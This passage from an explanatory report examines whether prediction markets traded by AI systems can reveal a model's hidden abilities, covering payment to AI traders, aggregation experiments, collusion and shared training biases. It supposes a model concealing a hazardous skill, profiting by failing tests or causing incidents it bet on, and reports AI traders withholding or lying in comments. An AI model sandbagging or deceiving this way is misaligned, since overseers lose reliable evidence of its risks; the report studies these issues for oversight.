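Intuitively, a trader can buy insurance at the common prior's odds, moving winnings to the outcome where they are worth more until moving more would gain nothing. Its stake then no longer pulls its report away from those odds, and information it receives later shifts the report by the right amount. This is hard to arrange for an AI system. M's private information may come from its training, before the sponsor can offer any insurance. There may also be no agreed prior for M's withdrawal, and if a withdrawn model has no use for money, no insurance payment can make up for that.

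### Paying an AI system

Resources can motivate an AI system only if it has aims that outlast its current task and believes that it will receive what it wins. There is very little evidence on whether AI systems meet either condition. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts. *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny and two co-authors, suggests that developers offer compensation for cooperation to AI systems that secretly have their own aims. In a prediction market, a human trustee could similarly hold the system's winnings and spend them as it asks.

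M would have good reason to doubt the offer. Developers often test models in invented situations, and Højmark and colleagues' method shows that they can also train a model to hold false beliefs, which could include belief in a trustee who doesn't exist. A public record of past payments would help only if M could check that it was real. It is also unclear whom the sponsor should pay, since M may run as thousands of copies and its developer may replace it with a retrained version before the contract resolves.

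The payment may also be too small. Suppose M is hiding its ability to pass the hazardous-skill test, and the market prices a pass at 5 cents. With b = 100, raising the price to M's true belief of 95% would earn it an average of $265. That won't persuade a system that expects to be withdrawn or retrained if it reveals the ability. A much larger payment might, but it would give a system the sponsor already suspects of deception control of substantial resources. M would also profit more from failing tests or causing incidents that it had bet on.

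A sponsor could test whether payment leads a model to bet honestly before relying on it. Researchers could train a model to conceal an ability they know it has, offer it money for accurate bets, and see whether its bets change. More accurate bets would be encouraging, but a model trained to conceal an ability may reveal it for less money than a model that has its own reason to conceal it.

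## Do AI traders combine what each knows better than averaging their answers would?

Even if AI traders bet according to their beliefs, a sponsor could instead ask each one for a probability and average the answers. A market is worth the extra trouble only if trading produces a better estimate than the average.

Suppose the earlier two-part task, finding a software flaw and writing code that exploits it, gains a third stage, covering M's tracks. The contract pays $1 only if M can do all three, and M again has an independent 50% chance of being able to do each. Traders A, B and C have each privately tested M on a different stage, and M passed every time. Each trader knows only one result, so each estimates a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that the contract will pay. The average of their estimates is also 0.25, but the three results together show that the contract will pay.

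In a market, traders can learn from each other's trades. Suppose the market opens at 0.50 and A moves the price to 0.25. B can tell that M passed A's test, because A would otherwise have moved the price to 0, so B raises it to 0.50. C can tell that M passed both earlier tests and raises the price to 1. If b = 100, A loses $69.30 while B and C gain $69.30 each. A's trade was still sensible, because given what A believed, it would gain $13.10 on average.

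Averaging does unusually badly in this example because M can do all three stages, which happens only one time in eight. Over all eight possible sets of results, the average has a mean squared error of 0.083, somewhat better than the 0.109 from always answering one in eight. Instead of averaging the answers, a sponsor who knows what each trader tested can also work out from three reports of 0.25 that M passed everything. The market has an advantage when the traders know who tested what and the sponsor doesn't.

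### Three models and four puzzles

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the economist Spyros Galanis tested whether language models can make this kind of inference. Three models, each with £1,000, took turns trading under an LMSR with b = 100. The contract paid £1 if an invented company met its profit target, which depended on whether sales had passed a million in each of three countries. Every trader knew the rule linking sales to profit and which countries the others had information about. The table shows the four versions and the median probability of the correct answer implied by the final price.

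| Version | The contract pays if sales passed a million in | What the traders privately saw | Correct price | Median probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two countries | One success each | 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | all three countries | Two saw a success, the third saw a failure | 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | all three countries | One success each | 1 | 0.73 |
| Hardest | exactly two countries | Two successes each | 0 | 0.50 |

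All four contracts are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem implies that ideal traders would reach the correct price in every version. The medium version is easier than the hard one because the trader who sees the failure can work out the answer alone. The hard version is the same problem as the three-stage task.

These medians come from the first 1,772 markets, which Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from the small open model Gemma 3 to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models formed twelve teams. Eight teams each consisted of copies of a single model, and the other four mixed different models. In another 1,728 markets that month, the same teams received a summary of the earlier results, but this didn't improve accuracy. In April, Galanis added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

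### The puzzle of the hats

The hardest version is a disguised form of a well-known puzzle about hats. Three girls are wearing hats that could be red or white. All three hats are red, but each girl can see only the other two. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red, then asks each girl in turn whether she knows the colour of her own. The first says no, so the other two hats can't both be white, or she would have known that hers was red. The second also says no. If the third girl's hat were white, the second would have known that her own was red. The third girl can therefore work out that her hat is red after hearing only that the other two don't know the colour of theirs.

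In the market, each of three traders sees the results for every country except its own, and the contract pays if exactly two countries succeeded. All three did. Trader 1 sees two successes and gives its own country an even chance, so it sets the price at 0.50. The others can infer that countries 2 and 3 didn't both fail, since trader 1 would then have set the price at 0. Trader 2 also sees two successes and leaves the price at 0.50. If country 3 had failed, trader 2 would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. Trader 3 should therefore infer from trader 2's decision not to move the price that country 3 succeeded and the contract is worthless.

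When Galanis asked the models about the hats puzzle in separate conversations, they described it fairly accurately. But none of their messages during the markets suggested that any of them had recognised it. People find this kind of reasoning difficult too. In one experiment Galanis cites, only 22% of participants managed four levels of it.

### What helped and what didn't

Half of the markets allowed public comments, and three honest messages would have been enough to settle any version of the question, but allowing comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. Giving each model two or three turns instead of one made no detectable difference either, and neither did telling it to maximise its profit over all its turns rather than just the current one. Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that none of these changes matters, but only because ideal traders would reach the right price anyway. These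 traders often didn't, so the results show that some obvious fixes failed. The evidence is weakest for the instruction about profits, because in the hard version the experiment couldn't have reliably detected an improvement even if the instruction had fixed the problem completely.

More capable teams made fewer extreme errors, although the typical market hardly improved. A model's profits rose with its own score on a general capability index and fell with its team's average score. Of the original eight models, only Gemini 3 Flash made money, and the average trader lost £46. Under an LMSR, a loss for the group means trading made the price less accurate, as measured by the logarithmic score. The average loss came largely from a minority of markets whose final prices put almost all the probability on the wrong answer.

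The frontier teams did better than the January teams on every version except the hardest. The share of markets that finished within 10 percentage points of the correct price rose from 69% to 81% in the easy version, from 69% to 100% in the medium one and from 44% to 51% in the hard one. In the hardest version it fell from 19% to 17%, but the frontier teams made fewer confident mistakes. The share of prices more than 90 points off fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended near 0.50 rose from 38% to 66%. Developers have released stronger models since April, and those may do better.

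### The same markets against an average

Galanis didn't compare the markets with an average of the traders' private beliefs, but we can calculate what that average would have been if each model had worked out its own probability correctly. In the easy version, each trader should believe 0.75, so the average would have a squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625.

| Version | Squared error of the average belief | January markets | Frontier markets |
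|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.063 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Medium | 0.028 | 0.195 | 0.000 |
| Hard | 0.563 | 0.346 | 0.294 |
| Hardest | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.293 |

The January markets beat the average only in the hard version, and part of that success may have been luck, because a team that tends to buy Yes will look good whenever the answer is yes. The weaker teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 in both the hard version, where the right price was 1, and the hardest, where it was 0.

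The medium and hard versions are a fairer test together, because they use the same contract but have opposite answers. Once the first two countries have succeeded, the two versions are equally likely. The mean squared error across both is 0.295 for the average belief, 0.270 for the January markets and 0.147 for the frontier markets. Trading added little for the weaker models and halved the error for the stronger ones. On the hats problem, a sponsor would have done slightly better with the average than with the market, even when frontier models were trading, although the sponsor would have learned nothing from an average of 0.50 either.

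The comparison favours averaging in one respect, because real models would sometimes miscalculate their private probabilities. But the markets also suffered from trading errors that separate reports would have avoided. In one transcript from the easy version, a model correctly put the chance of a payout at 75%. It then bought 534 shares, which raised the price from 0.50 to 0.995, and wrote that the new price was still below its estimate. On average, that trade would lose £65, while stopping at 0.75 would have earned £13. The other two traders bought 500 shares each. On its next turn, the first model wrote that the price was well above its estimate, but it didn't sell.

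### What the traders told each other

The same model told the other traders only that its analysis pointed to a higher probability than the price did. It left out the one fact that would have helped them, that its country had succeeded. Traders often withheld information like this. Galanis found that private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, and that the notes were longer on average in 99% of the markets that allowed comments. Because a short comment can still reveal everything, Galanis also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed, avoided or lied about the trader's private information. Traders withheld or lied more in the harder versions and when they had read the summary of earlier results.

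A trader that plans ahead should disclose more at its last trade, when it can no longer gain from secrecy. In a six-round market, trader 1 made its last trade in round 4 and trader 2 in round 5, but neither reliably disclosed more at that point. Disclosure rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that the traders knew would last nine rounds. This pattern could arise without planning. A market could last three, six or nine rounds, so the models may have been reacting to familiar numbers. Those rounds are also always trader 3's turns, so traders in that position may simply disclose more.

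This is mildly reassuring about strategic silence and bluffing. But Galanis couldn't tell whether the models were unable or unwilling to plan a deception, and a newer model might be good at it.

The transcripts also show that whether traders are honest can have little to do with whether prices are accurate. The model that believed 0.75 and pushed the price to 0.995 misreported its belief, but the price turned out to be right because the contract paid. In the hats problem, three traders could each honestly move the price to 0.50 and leave the sponsor with no information. Withholding evidence from a comment is also different from trading dishonestly, since a trader can do so and still move the price to exactly what it believes.

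### Human markets are not a high bar

Human traders also often fail to pool private information. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices*, analysed laboratory markets where the experimenters knew what each trader had been shown. Prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of the private information. The data covered 664 markets from five studies, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual design.

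Some designs do much worse. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, ran markets whose prices had no correlation with the asset's true value. The prices weren't especially volatile, so an observer could have mistaken them for a consensus.

Experiments since the 1980s have also shown human markets working well. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets*, Maresca (2026) reviews this work and reports that markets are more likely to pool traders' information when the traders have used the market before and all know how the payoffs work. The AI traders knew the payoffs but had little chance to gain experience, because each market started afresh and reading a summary of other markets is a poor substitute for trading and losing money in them.

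The human and AI results come from different tasks and measures, so they can't show which kind of trader is better. But they suggest that a sponsor should expect a market to miss some of what its traders privately know, whether they are human or AI.

### Averages and prices on real questions

*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* cites a comparison on 261 questions about real economic and policy events, in which prices set by human traders were more accurate than the mean of forecasts that people gave separately. The plain mean is easy to beat, though, because it gives careless forecasters as much weight as careful ones. In the human tournaments that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined, the median of thirty forecasts generally did better than the mean, since a few extreme answers can't move the median far.

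Getting several forecasts from language models may matter more than whether they are combined by mean or median. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean of ten forecasts had an error score of 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, both much better than one forecast chosen at random. Adding a supervisor, another AI agent that examines disagreements between the forecasts and tries to resolve them, improved substantially on the mean. A supervisor can use the forecasters' reasons, which a market price doesn't contain. None of these methods helps if all the forecasters make the same mistake, and the ten AI traders in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tended to fail together on hard questions.

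Market prices keep responding to news until a question resolves, so comparing them with AI forecasts requires choosing carefully which price to use. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the last market price before that model's training data ended. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) lets models search for information and uses the market price from about a minute before the forecasting deadline. With full access to information, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the benchmark's accuracy index. Without any search, all eight scored below the market, by up to 10.8 points.

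A good AI agent can therefore roughly match a market of mostly human traders on its own, but it may not add anything to that market. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. All four picked the same favourite in 92% of matches, and they disagreed only where the market was close to even. The agents seem mostly to have copied the market price with small changes. A new market on M's abilities would have no price to copy, so the agents might do much worse there than their record on football suggests.

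### When traders learn to hold back

AI traders behave less predictably in asset markets. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that some kept prices near the asset's true value while others produced speculative bubbles. When different models traded together, prices swung widely without any outside news. The more advanced models adapted to traders who follow price trends, and their profit-seeking trades could make the swings larger.

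Trading programs can also learn to keep information out of the price. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders that use Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running score for each action and mostly picks the one with the highest score. The programs were given the asset's value and traded in a market with a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and investors who ignored information about value. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less on their information than they would have if they were competing with each other. This raised their profits and made prices less informative.

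This happened in two ways. One occurred when there was little random trading and many investors ignored information. Each program traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the expected level. A large departure from that level triggered a period of aggressive trading that cut everyone's profits, and the threat of this kept the programs trading cautiously.

In other conditions, the programs colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive trade can lose heavily if random orders happen to go the wrong way. The program then gives that trade a low score and stops trying it, so the score is never corrected. But it repeats a trade that scores too well by luck until the score falls to the right level. Over time, the programs settle on cautious trades. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

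Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which these programs don't have. That is a fair objection to the word, but a sponsor loses information whatever the behaviour is called. A better reason for caution is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading to settle into this behaviour, which is very different from a language model trading a few contracts for a month.

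An LMSR also removes much of the incentive to hold back. Because the intermediate scores cancel, traders who share their winnings expect to earn the most by moving the price to their pooled estimate. In the simulated asset market, by contrast, holding back is profitable because the informed traders gain at the expense of people who trade at poor prices. The learning flaw could still appear under an LMSR, because honest trades often lose money, as trader A's did in the three-stage example, and a program that learns only from its own results might stop making them.

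Language models can keep prices high when they act as sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that three agents that valued future profits priced 36% above the competitive benchmark, but four priced only 11% above it and five only 3%. The coordination stopped when language models competed against Q-learning programs. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that pressure to make more profit increased collusion among sellers and that regulatory oversight reduced it.

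Some of what looks like collusion may be poor trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic auction experiment in which human traders reliably approach the competitive price. The language models never fully reached that price, and their prices varied more than people's in every round. An unusually high price is therefore weak evidence that AI sellers are coordinating. Similarly, if a prediction market stops short of the right price, its traders may be holding back, or they may not have worked out what the earlier trades meant.

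### When separate reports are the better choice

A sponsor that runs all the AI systems itself usually has little reason to make them trade. Rather than have three models trade on one document each, it could give all three documents to one model, or ask each model for its evidence and forecast and have a supervisor combine them. A market makes more sense when different organisations hold the information and won't share it. For example, a developer, an insurer and an independent evaluator might each have confidential test results on M and an AI agent that can trade on them.

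Even then, the traders must be able to reason about the question. The frontier models did well when one trader could settle the answer or had to draw a simple inference from another's trade. They were much less reliable when the answer depended on every trader's information, and they mostly failed when they had to interpret a trader's inaction. When a question depends on a long chain of such inferences, it is safer to collect separate reports, preferably with a note of what each forecaster has seen.

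Separate reports are also better when the sponsor wants to know what a particular model believes. The reports should be sealed so that nobody can copy an earlier answer. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system, each agent first submits a coded version of its forecasts that nobody can read or change, then reveals the forecasts after the deadline. The system scores each agent against both the market price and the outcome. An agent that repeats the price scores exactly zero against the price, which would expose the kind of copying that the World Cup agents seem to have done.

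The main drawback of separate reports is that each extra forecaster adds to the cost. With b = 100 and an opening estimate of 0.50, three forecasters could cost the sponsor up to $208, compared with $69 for a market.

A sponsor that can afford both a market and a separate set of forecasts could collect a forecast from every trader before the market opens and keep the forecasts secret until it closes. The sponsor would then know what each model believed before it saw any trades, and could check whether the final price or the median forecast was more accurate once the questions resolve. Detecting a small difference in accuracy would take hundreds of questions, but a difference as large as the one between the frontier markets and the average belief should be detectable with far fewer.

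## What happens to the price when the traders share biases from training?

Neither a market price nor a median of separate forecasts can cancel a mistake that every forecaster makes. AI systems may be prone to such mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. Shared mistakes can make the final price much less accurate, but they don't weaken the LMSR's reward for honesty. A trader's expected profit depends on its own belief and the current price, regardless of where the belief came from or how many other traders share it.

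### Honest traders and a wrong price

Suppose a contract pays if M passes a new test. The right starting odds of a pass are 1 to 1, but training has led every trader to start at 4 to 1. Traders A and B then each find a separate piece of evidence that M will fail, and each piece halves the odds.

The market opens at 0.50. A's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so A raises the price to 0.67. B infers A's evidence from that trade, adds its own, and arrives at odds of 1:1. B returns the price to 0.50, and neither trader wants to move it again. The correct odds are 1:4, which is a probability of 0.20.

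Both traders were honest, and both reasoned correctly about each other. Ostrovsky's theorem still holds, because it requires the traders to share a prior but not that the prior be right. The price ends where it began, so the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor has no sign of a problem until it sees that contracts like this one pay out only 20% of the time.

Further evidence makes the error in the probability smaller, but the odds stay four times too high. After ten such pieces of evidence, the price would be 0.4% instead of 0.1%, which hardly matters. The error matters more if the bias makes a danger look smaller, because models whose odds of a serious incident were four times too low would price a 3.9% risk at 1%.

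The price can also be wrong when traders share evidence without realising it. Suppose five traders start with correct odds of 1 to 1 and read the same report, which doubles the odds of a pass. If each assumes that the earlier traders had separate evidence, each doubles the odds again, and they reach 32 to 1. The price is then 0.97, although the report supports only 0.67. The sponsor could prevent this by publishing what each trader has read, but that wouldn't correct a wrong prior.

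### How many forecasters is a group worth?

Error correlation is the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. Suppose N forecasters have errors with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

The average of n independent forecasters would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

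n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | Three forecasters are worth | Ten are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula doesn't account for a bias of the same size on every question, because such a bias doesn't affect the correlation. Suppose ten forecasters all overstate every probability by 10 percentage points, and otherwise make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their error correlation is zero, so the formula counts them as ten independent forecasters. Averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error from 0.05 to 0.014, but adding more forecasters can't reduce it below 0.01. A sponsor therefore has to measure the average bias as well as the correlation.

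### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, by James Begin and eight co-authors, tests what correlated errors do to an LMSR market. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, traded on each question for three rounds with b = 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and each had one true answer and one false one. Every copy started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions.

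The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them gave about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. That gap is within the margin of error, and other runs of the same market reached 68.0% and 70.4%, so the safer conclusion is that ten copies did no better than one. Adding more copies didn't help, as accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% in markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies.

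Begin and colleagues also compared four small models from different developers. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

They attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one people preferred. They tested this by comparing versions of the same model saved before and after this step. For Tulu 3, an open model, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion one. In another pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version was right only 54% of the time, and a model that is close to guessing will have nearly random errors.

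The experiment is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike. However, correlation between copies largely measures how consistently a model answers, and consistency isn't a fault in itself. The larger Tulu model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so a sponsor would presumably prefer the later version despite its smaller effective number.

The comparison also can't show that preference training makes different developers' models err alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tried a related method called GRPO, which reinforces whichever of a model's sampled answers score above average. Across three open models, each with two prompts, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was very short and used some of the test questions, so this is weak evidence against the general claim, but it suggests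 that the effect doesn't always occur.

There are other reasons not to apply the figure of 1.4 directly to a market on M. The models date from 2024, and most were small. Models are likely to share errors on questions about misconceptions, because the misconceptions appear in every model's training text. The copies also followed a rough trading rule, spending a share of their money equal to the gap between their confidence and the price. A copy that was 95% confident would spend $45 of its first $100 and raise the price from 0.50 to 0.68, well short of 0.95. Finally, the effective number describes a simple average, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't derive it from the way LMSR prices move.

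They also compared the market with a debate, in which the copies read one another's arguments before giving a final answer. Some copies were told to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it.

| Honest and hostile copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when most copies were honest, probably because an argument can give reasons and a price can't. But misleading arguments spread just as easily, whereas hostile traders in a market have to spend money. In another test, a program made hostile traders skip a bet whenever the true answer already cost more than 65 cents. With eight hostile traders, market accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. The program made this choice for the traders, although Begin and colleagues describe it as adversaries deterring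 themselves, so a trader determined to mislead a regulator might well keep betting.

### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, covers more than 350 models and measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of exam questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

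Some of this agreement may be harmless. Models may pick the same wrong option because it is much closer to the truth than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

They also found that when one model grades another, it marks wrong answers as right if it would have made the same error. If a prediction market's sponsor used a language model to grade M's test, and that model shared the traders' misconceptions, the contracts would pay out as the traders expected. The prices would then look well calibrated because they matched incorrect grades.

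Newer models also seem to make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The models averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

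When traders share biases, a market could in principle do better than a vote, because a trader who knows the right answer can keep betting on it. But the traders who are wrong may be just as confident. In a small comparison of models on 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some of their wrong answers and were confident in them.

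Models might fail together only because some questions are hard for everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this by having nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much its 100 human labellers disagreed. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the correlation dropped to 0.06, so difficulty seems to explain little of it. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together.

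Correlations between forecasting errors are more relevant to markets, but they are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), which raises the correlation because all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions that resolved Yes half the time, would have an error correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts were unrelated. All three models also overstated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. This is more worrying, because averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they share.

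### Biases about AI systems themselves

A market on M would be most vulnerable to shared biases about AI systems, which none of these studies measured. One reason to expect such biases is that every model Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its own success.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. If models overrate only their own work, banning each model from trading in markets about itself would remove this bias from the price. If they overrate AI systems in general, the ban wouldn't be enough, because the remaining traders would share the bias.

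The second possibility looks quite plausible, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of themselves mostly fit AI assistants in general. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model and a Qwen model to predict which exam questions each of them would get right. Each model predicted the other's results about as well as the other predicted its own. If models judge one another from the same general knowledge, they will probably share its errors.

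Developers also train models to talk about themselves in particular ways. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models from eight developers to rate their own traits, and nearly all placed themselves towards the "knowledgeable" end of the scale. Training can also discourage claims. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) sets out to measure trained denial in 115 models, though of inner states rather than abilities. Neither study tests whether a model that has learned to sound capable and harmless carries those habits into its bets or drops them when asked for a probability.

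*Beyond Confidence* (2026) comes closer to measuring shared self-assessments. It examines how closely different models' rankings of tasks match when the models rate their confidence, ability and expected effort. But similar rankings don't show a shared bias, because models that judged the tasks correctly would also agree.

A sponsor could make the missing measurement for fairly little money. It would ask several models to estimate M's chance of solving each of a few hundred tasks, run M many times on each task, and subtract M's actual success rate from each forecast. The average difference would show the bias, and the correlation between the models' remaining errors would show whether they misjudge the same tasks. If M ran only once on each task, the measurement would have most of the same problem as Spiro's.

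### Finding traders with different errors

Recruiting models from several developers can reduce shared errors, but models from different companies can still make similar ones. Begin and colleagues lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 by mixing models, which raises the upper limit from 1.5 effective forecasters to 2.5. But when Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.9. The most similar pair in the full panel was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

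Mixing strong and weak models increases independence more, but it can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same questions, a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

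The best model to add is one that is accurate and makes different errors from the others. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best team used two forecasts from an open model that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but dropping it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers, who work at a forecasting company, chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so the exact gains are probably too optimistic. The method is still sensible, and a sponsor should choose traders by comparing their errors on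 resolved questions rather than by developer.

Different prompts can also help. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that agents given different documents were less prone to herding than agents given the same ones.

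But giving traders different evidence doesn't remove a prior they share. In the opening example, A and B already had independent evidence. It would take two more pieces of the same strength to bring the price down to 0.20, and by then the correct price would be 0.06.

### Human traders

People seem to make more varied errors than models. On Kohli's three language tasks, ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, while nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. People also still forecast better than models in some settings. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 15 models had mean squared errors 1.6 to 2.6 times those of Manifold's prices from when each model's training data ended. The models answered without searching, so agents with current news would probably do better.

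Human traders may still share some of the models' biases, since the models learned from human writing. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' errors and those people made before ChatGPT. Five areas are too few to be confident in that result. People can also ask a model before they trade, which would bring its errors back into the market. Spiro found no clear sign that this had happened on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

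A sponsor that wants human traders for their independence would therefore need people who know something about M and form a view before consulting a model. It would also have to pay them enough to do the work, since an LMSR with b = 100 offers an expected profit of at most $19.30 for correcting the price in the opening example.

### A trader who profits from the bias

A trader who doesn't share the bias can profit from it. Suppose trader C has seen that similar contracts priced at 0.50 paid out only 20% of the time. C can earn that $19.30 by lowering the price to 0.20, but needs $91.60 to do so.

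C may also have to lower the price more than once. If the other traders think C is mistaken, they will expect to profit by raising the price back to 0.50, which costs them $47.00. C then needs another $91.60 to lower it, or about $1.95 for every dollar the biased traders spend. If ten of them spend $100 each, C needs roughly $1,950. On an exchange that matches orders, the formula from Smart and colleagues' simulation implies that C would need five sixths of all the money to bring the price within five points of 0.20.

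C gains more influence over the price if traders keep their winnings from one contract to the next. Each time the others raise the price and C lowers it, C gains an average of $19.30 at their expense, so after enough contracts C could have most of the money. For this to happen, contracts must resolve often and the bias must stay the same. Some evidence suggests that traders like C can sustain a market. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites a study of real LMSR markets in which a small minority of informed traders earned the profits, and markets that included them produced better forecasts.

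C could be an AI system, provided it learns from records of what models have actually done. Xiao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the past successes and failures of eight models. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers, its stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 16 percentage points. When the Qwen model judged the same answers, the average gap was about 2 points. The Qwen model was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question until the researchers adjusted it using 5% of the new results. It also saw each answer before judging it, which a trader betting before M's test couldn't do.

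If the sponsor has the same records, it may not need C. It could adjust the price after trading, dividing the odds by four in the opening example. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* tested a more general version, which learned from 160 earlier questions how to weight the 15 models. On 94 new questions, its mean squared error was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average. The method gave more weight to models with unusual errors, and accuracy had little effect on the weights. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so much of the improvement may have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. Even so, this kind of correction requires no trading capital from the sponsor, and the biased traders can't undo it by buying the price back up.

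## How can a market price risks that resolve late or never?

A sponsor can correct a shared bias only with a record of settled contracts, and the worst risks may never produce that record. Contracts on M's test scores settle within weeks. Contracts on a serious incident settle within about a year, though the outcome may be disputed first. Polymarket sends contested outcomes to a vote among holders of a digital token, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). A contract on whether AI systems will cause a global catastrophe by 2050 could tie up traders' money for decades, and if the catastrophe happens, the exchange may no longer exist to pay the winners.

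### What waiting does to a price

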